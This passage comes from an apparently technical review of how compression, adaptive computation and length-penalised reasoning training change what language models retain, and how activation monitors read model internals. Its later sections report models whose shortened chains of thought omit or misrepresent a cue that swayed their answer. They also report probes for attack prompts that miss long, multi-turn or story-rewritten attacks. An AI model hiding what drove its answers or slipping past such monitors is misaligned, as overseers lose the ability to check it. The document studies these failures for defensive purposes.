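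The changed images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of the changed images required telling apart similar categories, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, compared with 9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruning worsens performance on the long tail of unusual images. But 20% of the changed images had a wrong or inadequate label and 59% showed several objects, so some had no single right answer, and a different prediction for those images isn't necessarily a loss.

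*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on text, using BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network. In one task, judging how two sentences relate, pruned and unpruned BERT models disagreed on 3% of examples when 20% of the weights were removed and on 13% when 90% were removed, using one of the gentlest of the eight pruning methods tested. The examples they disagreed on tended to be longer and harder to read, and accuracy fell much further on them than on average. In two datasets of documents sorted by topic, the disagreements affected common and rare topics alike, so class frequency alone is not enough to identify vulnerable inputs.

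Larger language models showed a similar gap between average scores and particular abilities. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) reported that pruning 30–35% of the weights already harmed factual question answering, although developers of pruning methods had claimed no significant loss up to 50–60%.

### A shared order of failure

Later studies disagreed about which abilities fail first, partly because raw scores on different kinds of questions are not comparable. If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 85% to 55%, it has lost half of its margin over the 25% it would get by guessing. That is the same proportional loss as a fall from 60% to 30% on open questions, where guessing rarely works.

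In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. They corrected for guessing and varied the type of damage separately from the task. The 16 tasks included adding numbers, naming capitals, copying a nonsense word and answering science questions. Each task came in four formats: choosing between candidates, writing the bare answer, writing it as JSON, and writing it twice.

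They damaged the models in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random neurons and removing random layers. The other three were real compression methods:

- Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of the input it acts on, and removes the weights with the smallest products.
- SparseGPT also prunes, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.
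- GPTQ rounds the weights, also with compensation.

For each task in each format, they fitted the share of ability that remains after damage d as

c(d) = exp(−n h(d))

Here h(d) is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the task's *fragility*. Suppose one task has a fragility of 0.5 and another has 2. At a damage strength of 0.5, the network keeps 78% of its ability on the first task and 37% on the second. At a strength of 1, it keeps 61% and 14%. More damage lowers both scores but never changes which task is more fragile.

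The formula fitted well, and the tasks' order of fragility was nearly the same under different kinds of damage. Within a model, the median correlation between the tasks' fragilities was 0.90 for two kinds of random damage and 0.875 for compression and random damage. The compression result is surprising because compression methods choose what to change by its effect on sample text, so they could easily have protected different abilities.

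### What makes a task or fact fragile

One predictor of fragility is the undamaged model's *margin* on a task, which Wang and Bagci measured as the average gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong candidate. An answer stays correct as long as its margin exceeds the disturbance the damage causes. Combined with the exponential formula, this implies that fragility is proportional to a power of the margin. The median fitted power across models was close to −2, which would mean that doubling the margin cuts fragility to a quarter. The fitted powers ranged from about −0.7 to −3.1. In six of seven models, margins predicted fragility better than the undamaged model's accuracy did.

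Models tend to lose facts with rare answers first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The rank correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for science questions, but only 0.08 for codes that the model could copy from the prompt. The toy models in the previous section also lost their rarest features first, but because of a narrow layer.

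This result seems to conflict with *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), which, as Wang and Bagci describe it, found that compression damaged knowledge about obscure entities less than knowledge about popular ones. They suggest the results differ because of what each study counted. A question about an obscure French village has an obscure subject, but its answer may be "France". In their data on capitals, the capital's frequency predicted survival when they held the country's frequency constant, but the country's frequency did not predict survival when they held the capital's constant. The other study also included questions that the undamaged model had not known. Wang and Bagci did not reanalyse its data, so their explanation is untested.

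The answer format had the largest effect. Compared with choosing the answer, writing it bare was 1.4 times as fragile under compression, writing it in JSON was 2.1 times as fragile, and writing it twice was 6.5 times as fragile. Much of this reflects trouble with the template, since damaged models could still give the bare answer correctly in 69% of the cases where they failed to write it twice.

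### Forecasting the loss

One can forecast which facts compression will remove by damaging the model at random many times and recording how often each fact survives. If the model still gives the correct capital for one country in 90% of the damaged versions and for another in 30%, the second fact should disappear first. The rank correlation between survival under random damage and survival under compression was 0.69 for Wanda, 0.71 for SparseGPT and 0.58 for GPTQ. The correlation was 0.23 to 0.37 for answer frequency alone and only 0.09 to 0.13 for the model's margin on each fact. Margins are therefore little use for ranking facts within a task, though they help to rank whole tasks.

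These correlations are too low for confident predictions about any single fact. They also depend on pooling many damaged versions. When Wang and Bagci compared which items survived single runs of two kinds of damage, the median agreement was only 0.26.

Using the formula to forecast how much accuracy will remain also requires an estimate of the compression's strength. Wang and Bagci made this estimate from the compressed model's scores on four tasks, then predicted its scores on the other twelve. The table gives the median error in percentage points over the three compression methods.

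| Basis of the forecast | Median error |
|---|---|
| Every task loses the same share of its ability | 20.0–21.3 |
| Margins of the undamaged model | 13.3–14.2 |
| Fragilities measured in other model families | 11.7–12.5 |
| Fragilities measured in the model itself | 11.0–11.8 |

Someone could therefore use published fragilities and skip the random damage. An error of 11 points is still large for deciding whether a model is fit for use, and it missed the 10-point target that Wang and Bagci set in advance. But two runs of the same random damage at the same strength differed by about 12 points, so there may be little room for improvement.

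The forecast has clear limits:

- It covers short answers. On longer tasks such as writing code and reasoning step by step, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same position under noise and Wanda, fewer than the 75% that Wang and Bagci had required.
- Different models did not share an order under GPTQ. The median correlation between models was 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for Wanda and SparseGPT, although only six pairs of models could be compared.
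- The tests of individual facts cover only capitals and one set of science questions.

Damage from compression is also hard to detect without known correct answers. The model's confidence fell more slowly than its accuracy, and none of three signals that can be measured without those answers, such as how often the model broke a template, reliably predicted the loss in a new model. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* reports that models often remained fairly confident in answers that compression had made wrong, though this varied between models and methods. Anyone deploying a compressed model would need to test it on questions with known answers.

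### Why perplexity understates the loss

Engineers usually compare quantization methods by *perplexity*, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Losing rare facts hardly affects this average. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a rare fact, and compression makes the model lose almost all of these facts, lowering the probability of the right token from 50% to 0.5%. The loss on that token rises by 4.6, but the average rises by only 0.0046, which raises perplexity by less than half a percent.

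In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the activations entering every linear layer to 4 bits in four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They did not quantize the weights in the main tests. At well-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on factual questions answered without a source text fell by 10–23%.

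Those percentages are on different scales, so the comparison proves little by itself. A control experiment on Llama-3.2-3B is more convincing. Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error with Gaussian noise of the same overall size. Perplexity was almost the same, 8.94 with noise and 8.84 with rounding. Yet of the 777 questions the model had answered correctly before, it got 506 wrong with noise and 227 wrong with rounding. Perplexity was better at ranking settings. In 33 of 34 comparisons between settings of the same model, the one with the higher perplexity also lost more factual accuracy.

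At the best 4-bit setting, the four models each lost 43–51% of the facts that none of the other three could produce before rounding. For facts that all of the other three could produce, the loss was 6–9% in three of the models and 19% in the smallest.

A fact that other models don't know might simply be one that this model was unsure of. To check this, Sathyanarayanan and Xu fitted a regression that predicted each loss from the number of other models that knew the fact and from the model's own confidence in the right answer before rounding. Each additional model that knew a fact multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46. If a fact that no other model knows has a 50% chance of being lost, one that all three know has about a 9% chance. After controlling for the number of models that knew the fact, confidence had no clear effect. This fits the weak link that Wang and Bagci found between a fact's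 margin and its survival.

The number of other models is only a stand-in for how firmly a model stores a fact, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu did not count how often the facts occur in training text. But noise removed the same kind of fact as rounding, which is further evidence that which facts are lost depends more on the facts themselves than on the type of damage.

### When rounding deletes a signal

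Perplexity is a less reliable guide when rounding sets many values to zero. To avoid those zeros, engineers often *rotate* the activations before rounding and undo the rotation afterwards. The rotation mixes the numbers so that no single one is very large. A standard rotation turns the earlier list of 8, 0.4, 0, 0 into 4.2, 3.8, 4.2, 3.8. The step size is now 0.6, and rounding gives 4.2, 3.6, 4.2, 3.6. Undoing the rotation gives 7.8, 0.6, 0, 0, so the small number is inaccurate but not lost.

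Without rotation, 93–98% of the values entering one type of layer became zero, which removed 19–31% of the signal's energy. With a full rotation, zeroing removed about 0.5% of the energy.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu showed how harmful this deletion can be by quantizing one point in the residual stream to 3 bits. The models kept 0.1% of their ability to copy a token that had followed the current one earlier in the text. They kept 68% when random noise of the same size was added instead, and 98% when the rounding was done in a rotated basis. The size of an error is therefore not enough to forecast its effect.

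The *crest factor*, the largest value in an activation divided by its root-mean-square, takes little compute and can warn of accuracy loss. In Qwen3-4B, it flagged one layer input that had been rotated only in separate blocks, a common shortcut. Rotating that input in full cut the accuracy drop on one set of factual questions from 11.2 to 6.0 points. But among unrotated models, the crest factor did not predict which would do worst on benchmarks.

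### Training with mostly zero weights

Pruning usually starts from a network trained with all its weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead made the weights sparse during training so that the models would be easier to understand. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

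With so few connections, a model has less opportunity to spread one feature over many neurons. To measure this, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest *circuit* (set of connected parts) that could perform each one with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

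One circuit needs only nine connections to close quoted text with the right quotation mark, single or double. An early layer computes two numbers, one that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position.

A circuit can also show in advance where a model will fail. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 give only 0.01. The researchers correctly predicted that long lists would cause errors. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

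At a fixed total size, a model with fewer nonzero weights is easier to interpret but predicts text less well. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More complex tasks still produced circuits in which a concept was spread over several parts. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights appear to have an understandable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

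Gao and colleagues measured how much sparsity increased average loss, so their results do not show which facts a sparse model fails to learn. They did find that sparse and ordinary models predict largely the same tokens badly.

### Lost answers and erased information

Even when a compressed model can no longer name a country's capital, its activations may still contain the answer. Testing this is harder than testing for a feature of the input, because the prompt gives only the country and the capital has to come from the model's weights. A strong probe could memorise the capitals during training and then need only to identify the country, so it could answer correctly even if the activations didn't contain the capital. A fair test would have to train the probe on some countries and evaluate it on others.

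None of the main studies in this section ran such a test for lost facts. Hooker, Tropeano, Wang and their colleagues compared outputs. Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe knowledge as "removed", but their evidence about facts also comes from the models' answers. Their main experiments left the weights unchanged, so the model still stored every lost fact and could state it again once the rounding stopped.

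In Wang and Bagci's tests, damaged models often failed to write an answer twice but could write it once, and they could choose a correct answer more reliably than they could produce it. This is indirect evidence that a wrong output in a harder format does not always mean the model has lost the fact.

*Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) asked whether compression destroys knowledge or merely displaces it. The study compared attention and activation matrices layer by layer, and tried to restore performance with small additions to the model. After quantization to 3 bits, a trained prompt with only 0.1 million parameters raised Llama-7B's score on one set of factual questions from 18.0% to 20.5%. So few parameters could hardly store many new facts, which suggests the model still held some of the answers. But the average over nine tasks rose by only 0.6 points, and the prompt may simply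 have helped the model give the expected kind of answer.

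## What is dropped when a network must pay for computation?

Pruning and quantization reduce the compute needed for each step of a network's computation. Developers can also train a network to take fewer steps. They can add a penalty for processing time to the training loss, cap the number of tokens that a layer may process, or reward a model for reasoning more briefly before it answers. These three methods discourage computation that improves the output too little to justify the compute it uses, but they don't directly limit what an activation can store.

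### A charge for every step

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, carrying forward a state that it normally updates once per item. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) allowed several updates per item and added a *halting unit*, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each update. The network moves to the next item when these numbers add up to at least 0.99.

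Suppose the halting values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4:

1. After two steps the total is 0.8, so the network continues.
2. After three steps the total is 1.2, so it stops.
3. The last step counts only for the *remainder*, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The network carries forward an average of its three states, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
4. The charge is the number of steps plus the remainder, 3.2, multiplied by a penalty weight τ. Training adds this to the ordinary loss.

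Gradient descent can't change a whole number of steps gradually, so it reduces the remainder instead. Raising the first halting value to 0.6 lowers the penalty to 3.1τ. Raising it to 0.7 makes the halting values sum to 1 after two steps, and the penalty drops to 2.3τ.

When networks were penalized for the *expected* number of steps, they kept the penalty low by giving the first step nearly all the weight, but they carried on computing. They made the final state so large that it still dominated the average.

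One of Graves's tasks was to tell whether a list with up to 64 nonzero entries contained an odd number of ones. Networks limited to one step got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With the computation penalty τ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%, and the better networks used more steps on longer lists. When τ was too high, the networks used about the same number of steps for every list, and errors rose sharply on longer lists, which needed the most computation.

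Harder problems did not always take more steps. In a task with chains of logic gates, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate. When predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, networks took extra steps at spaces and even more at commas and full stops, where a new word or clause begins. They took no extra steps on random ID numbers, which are very hard to predict, presumably because more computation would not have helped.

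### Letting tokens skip layers

An ordinary transformer applies every layer to every token, and it tends to rely on all of them. *LayerSkip* (2024) describes a model that needed all 32 layers to predict the word "for" at the start of a loop in a program. Models usually need some specific training to predict well with fewer layers.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, set a fixed budget instead of a penalty. Before a block of the transformer, a small router gives each token a score r, computed as a weighted sum of its activation x. The tokens with the highest scores go through the block, and the others go around it:

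- processed: x becomes x + r·f(x), where f is the block's computation, which also draws on the other processed tokens
- skipped: x stays x

The best version applied this to every other block and let through only 256 of 2,048 tokens. A 220-million-parameter model of this kind slightly outperformed an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same total computation, and each training step was upwards of 60% faster. Choosing the tokens at random gave much worse results.

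Less is known about which tokens skip blocks. In a preliminary analysis, Raposo and colleagues found that tokens processed by more blocks tended to have less certain predictions. Studies that compare types of token have conflicting results. In *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026), very small models used less computation on punctuation, spaces and predictable characters. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports an average exit depth of 3.58 for spaces and 4.25 for words. It describes this pattern as typical of the field since Graves, but Graves found extra steps at spaces.

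The conflict may depend partly on whether a token is being read or predicted. A space is easy to predict, but a network that has just read one must predict the next word, which is hard. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted tokens by what the model was predicting and found that determiners such as "the" became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. But *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) found that nouns could exit earlier than determiners and punctuation, so token type alone is a poor predictor of what a model will skip.

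### What a skipped layer leaves behind

When a token skips a block, its activation stays the same. Skipping therefore erases nothing at that position, but the activation lacks whatever the block would have added.

Suppose an activation stores two coin tosses, a and b, and the next block would have added a XOR b as a third number. If the token skips that block, a linear probe can still read a and b but not their XOR. Only a probe that can multiply could compute the XOR from a and b.

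The more powerful probe computes the XOR itself, so it would succeed whether or not the network had computed it. A monitor that detects malicious intent has the same problem. If it is powerful enough to infer intent from a stored copy of the request, it may flag the request correctly without showing that the model had inferred the intent. A simple probe is therefore the better test of whether the network did the computation.

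Skipping a block also affects other tokens, because later tokens can't attend to the skipped token at that block, as Raposo and colleagues point out. In their best model the next block processes every token, so later tokens can attend to it there. With *early exit*, a token stops partway and skips all the remaining layers. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) notes that this leaves gaps in the stored state that later tokens attend to, which the system has to fill with a substitute. If a token exits at layer 20, a monitor built to read layer 25 has no real activation to read for that token.

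### Paying for written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers train them by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several responses to a question and training makes the highest-reward ones more likely. To shorten the reasoning, developers make the reward depend on length.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a correct one

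1 − α σ((L − μ)/s)

where L is the response's length, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to the same question. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) keeps the penalty between 0 and α. Take α = 0.2, a mean of 4,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000. Correct responses of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens then earn 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Even a very long correct response earns more than 0.8, so it always beats a wrong one. Comparing responses to the same question avoids punishing hard questions for needing more work.

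They trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems:

| Problems | Reduction in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| School level (GSM8K) | about 50% | similar |
| Harder (MATH) | 30% | 1% lower |
| Competition (AIME 2024) | 16% | slightly higher |

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, penalized each token more heavily on questions that the model usually solves. This halved average token use without a significant loss of accuracy. The ratio of tokens used on hard problems to tokens used on easy ones rose from 2.4 to 5.4.

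Cruder penalties remove necessary work. In an initial experiment for *Think Right* (2025), simply favouring shorter responses drastically reduced both length and accuracy. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) reports that a simple length penalty often cut more tokens than its own method, but reward during training was substantially lower.

### Which steps disappear

Xiang and colleagues counted words associated with different kinds of reasoning before and after training.

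| Kind of reasoning | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | 7.1 | 2.4 | −66% |
| Backtracking | 34.9 | 13.3 | −62% |
| Planning | 24 | 10.8 | −55% |
| Setting up the problem | 17.1 | 7.9 | −54% |
| Exploring alternatives | 82.9 | 43.2 | −48% |

The responses shrank by about half, so checking and backtracking became rarer even relative to length. Other methods don't show this so clearly. In *Leash* (2025), average length fell 63%, from 16,900 to 6,200 tokens, and expressions such as "recheck" fell 61%, so rechecking was about as frequent per token as before. Planning words declined throughout training. *AALC* (2025) found that backtracking, checking, setting subgoals and listing cases all became less frequent as responses got shorter.

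Both *Leash* and *AALC* attribute the savings mainly to removing redundant reasoning. Accuracy stayed stable under the better methods, which supports this explanation for mathematics problems of the kind tested. But a word count doesn't show whether a removed check was pointless or would have caught a rare mistake, and losing checks of the second kind would barely change average accuracy.

### Whether shorter reasoning is harder to check

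A person or another model can read a chain of thought for signs that something improper influenced the answer. *Monitorability* is how well this works, and Guan and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure it. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied that measure to three models before and after three kinds of length training. They added a misleading cue to a question, and a monitor that saw only the chain of thought had to tell whether the cue had changed the answer. The score rewards catching real influence and avoiding false alarms.

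When the cue was a user's personal views, the score never fell by more than 0.08, although some chains were 70% shorter. Even very short chains mentioned the user's views. The other cues were sentences in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less on these, but with the smallest length target, 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2, and one fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's chains than on their final length.

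Heavy shortening hid the cue's influence in two ways. When one model gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that its chain had ignored the cue in 40% of cases, up from 6%. Another model still mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument in 37% of cases, up from 11%.

The researchers also tested *faithfulness*, measured by how much a model's chain of thought helps another model predict its answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the trained models answered less consistently. One original model answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and almost never for anyone else. After training, it still named glucose as the main factor in its chains of thought, but its answers followed glucose less reliably.

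Evidence on other length penalties is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that monitorability fell on simple tasks.

### Whether the model still computes a step it doesn't write

A model that stops writing a step may have stopped doing it, or may still do it internally. For example, to name the birthplace of a novel's author, a model first has to identify the author. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, cites controlled evidence that models can recall and use this kind of intermediate fact internally before writing it down. It also cites evidence that activations can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the model has finished writing its reasoning.

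Activations can also hold more than the written steps express. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied the activation of a single token from a chain of thought about an arithmetic problem into a second run, where the model had to answer the same problem directly. This often produced the right answer, even when the original chain had ended in a wrong one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks. But these activations came from chains the model wrote, so they don't show that it would have computed the same things without writing a chain.

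*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-examines an earlier finding that models work out intermediate answers only while writing a chain of thought. In the earlier work, probes applied before the chain began identified the intermediate answer 51% of the time and the final answer 18% of the time, compared with 95–100% inside the chain. The new probes reached 64% and 32% before the chain. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the two places they had probed, from layer 12 onwards, the intermediate answer the model then wrote did not change in any of 40 tests, so the model was not using what the probes had read there. When no chain was written, the tests were too weak to show whether the model still computes the intermediate answer.

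Models don't easily learn to do reasoning steps internally instead of writing them out, and *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses why. Its method trains the model's internal states to match the reasoning steps the model no longer writes. The method performed about as well as written reasoning and ran 54 times as fast. A length penalty gives no such guidance because it rewards only a correct answer and a short response.

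No published study appears to have compared a model's activations before and after length-penalised training, so nobody has shown whether the model still makes the missing checks and plans without writing them down. The medical questions provide partial evidence. When the cue changed an answer but the chain of thought didn't mention it, information about the cue must still have passed through the activations, so an activation monitor might be able to find it. But the model may never have computed that the cue was the reason for its answer, in which case a monitor would have to infer that connection.

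## Can an activation monitor read what the output no longer shows?

Activation monitors can detect many details that a model's answer leaves out. In recent tests, though, much of what they detected was also available from the model's output scores or the conversation text.

### Building a monitor

Kramár and colleagues built their monitors for Gemini 2.5 Flash in four steps:

1. **Label examples.** Cybersecurity experts sorted prompts into attacks and harmless requests. The harmless set included *hard negatives*, which resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach.
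2. **Choose a layer.** The researchers ran each prompt through the model and stored the activations from one middle layer. Early layers may not yet have put the property into a readable form, and late layers may have given it up to prepare the next word.
3. **Train a reader.** A linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens. An *attention probe* also learns how much each token should count towards the average.
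4. **Set a threshold.** A lower threshold flags more prompts, so it misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms.

For the attention probe, a small network first converts each activation x into a vector y. The score is then

Σ exp(q·y)(v·y) / Σ exp(q·y)

where both sums run over the tokens. The learned vector v measures how harmful a token looks, and q measures how much attention it deserves. The full probe adds up several such scores, each with its own q and v.

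Because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than detections. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. In a million short prompts that included 100 attacks, it would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose thresholds using a weighted error that counted the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. False alarms on hard negatives counted less than either.

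### When the inputs change

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on fairly short prompts, because storing activations for very long ones takes too much memory. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with computer code, often to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and on conversations that became malicious over several turns. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini itself, which classified the prompts from their text.

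| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best window of ten tokens (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
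| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Prompt length alone can explain why the attention probe failed. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each get 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they get 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 2% in a prompt of 900,000.

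Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but gives every token a chance to raise a false alarm. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at 1,000 tokens and a 59% chance at 900,000. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum reduces the effect of isolated false readings.

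The window probe read the same layer as the linear probe and missed only 3% of long attacks, so the layer still contained signs of an attack, even though a simple average could not detect them.

Other changes remain a problem. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini missed 21% when reading the text. Training on long prompts worked about as well as the window method but took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the probe for clear cases and passing uncertain ones to Gemini. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

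These monitors read only users' prompts, which are also available as text. Their success therefore does not show that activations reveal anything the text doesn't.

### What the output scores reveal

Besides the word it prints, a model's output includes the scores it gave every token in its vocabulary to choose that word. These scores are called *logits*, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple, 2026) compares what probes can read from the logits with what they can read from the residual stream.

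They gave three vision-language models computer-drawn scenes of three to ten objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?", to be answered in one word. They also made blurred and noisy copies of the images, which often changed the answer from yes to no. They then trained probes to predict facts about each image from three sources:

- the residual stream at the point where the model answers, using whichever layer worked best
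- the scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, estimated with a *tuned lens*, which learns to convert a middle layer's activation into output scores
- the highest scores at the final layer, from two of them up to several hundred

The table shows results for linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B. The target is the object in the question. Most rows give accuracy, but the last two give errors, so lower is better there.

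| Fact about the image | Guessing | Residual stream | "Yes" and "no" at every layer | Top 2 scores | Top 80 or so | Top 600 or so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of noise | 33% | 100% | 98% | 51% | 97% | 100% |
| Target's shape | 33% | 100% | 100% | 37% | 98% | 100% |
| Target's colour | 12% | 78% | 66% | 14% | 75% | 78% |
| Target's size | 50% | 83% | 73% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Target's material | 50% | 78% | 66% | 51% | 65% | 76% |
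| Amount of noise (squared error) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.78 | 1.18 | 0.88 |

The top two scores, for "yes" and "no", reveal mainly the noise. An information bottleneck would also keep the noise, because it changes the answer, and drop the target's material, which usually doesn't. The two scores reveal even the noise only roughly. The error is 0.77, not far below the 1.00 that comes from always guessing the average, although Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the accuracy as high.

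The probe recovers much more from larger sets of scores. With about 80 final scores, it did roughly as well as with the same number of tuned-lens values, which require access to the model's internals. With 600, it could read the target's properties almost as well as from the residual stream. The model computes each score as a different weighted sum of the entries in its final activation, after a normalisation step. Two such sums contain little information about an activation with thousands of dimensions, but 600 can contain a good deal. A detail that doesn't affect the balance between "yes" and "no" can still shift the scores of other words.

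Some of these facts were easier to read than the table suggests, because every question names the target's shape and most also name another property. A probe could have picked those up from the question instead of the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore looked separately at properties the question had not mentioned. Probes read these less accurately than the mentioned ones, but still well above chance.

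The probes did not recover everything from the residual stream either. They were used to detect which colours, sizes, materials and shapes appeared among the other objects. On two of these four properties, they scored only 56–67% across the three models, where guessing gives 50%. The missing details may have been stored in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at the image's own token positions, which were not probed.

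The pattern was similar for ordinary photographs. A probe on Llama's residual stream detected whether the picture contained a person with 93% accuracy when the question was about something else. Using only the top two scores was no better than guessing, but using about 80 gave 76% accuracy and about 500 gave 90%.

Outsiders usually see fewer scores. Many companies let customers see the top 20 scores for each answer, and a probe's accuracy on the target's colour fell from 78% to 36% when it used only those. Someone trying to extract private details would also need labelled examples to train the probe. About 100 queries were enough to beat chance, and accuracy levelled off at around 5,000.

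### Subtracting the model's own confidence

If output scores carry so much information, an activation monitor may only repeat what they already reveal. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tests whether activations show how badly a model will predict the next token, beyond what the model's confidence shows. This is a narrow question, and the paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

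The *loss* on a token is −log of the probability that the model gave it. Confidence, the probability of the model's top choice, already predicts much of the loss, because an unsure model is more often wrong. Carmichael's method removes this part:

1. Fit a regression that predicts each token's loss from the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector.
2. Label each token according to whether its loss was higher or lower than the regression predicted.
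3. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the activations of one layer.
4. On new text, compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, holding confidence and length constant. This is a *partial correlation*.

In GPT-2, the correlation was 0.51 without these controls and 0.29 with them. Across 14 models, the controls removed 44% to 76% of the correlation, with an average of 60%. A developer who reports only the uncontrolled figure could greatly overstate what such a monitor adds.

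The remaining correlation also depends on how much of the output one controls for, since confidence is only a single number. When Carmichael controlled for the entropy of the output probabilities as well as confidence, GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.21. In a separate test, he controlled for the predictions of a small network that took the whole final layer as input, and a correlation of 0.14 remained. Controlling for a stronger network's predictions might leave even less.

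### A signal that faded during training

Carmichael then applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same data with a similar procedure. Three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, ended with a partial correlation of about 0.10. Six other configurations ended between 0.21 and 0.38.

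Pythia's developers also released copies saved during training, so Carmichael could follow the signal over time in two models of equal width.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and attention heads | 16 and 8 | 24 and 16 |
| Partial correlation after 256 steps | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Partial correlation at the end | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Also controlling for the final layer, after 256 steps | 0.08 | 0.07 |
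| Also controlling for the final layer, at the end | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Final perplexity (lower is better) | 20.6 | 18.4 |

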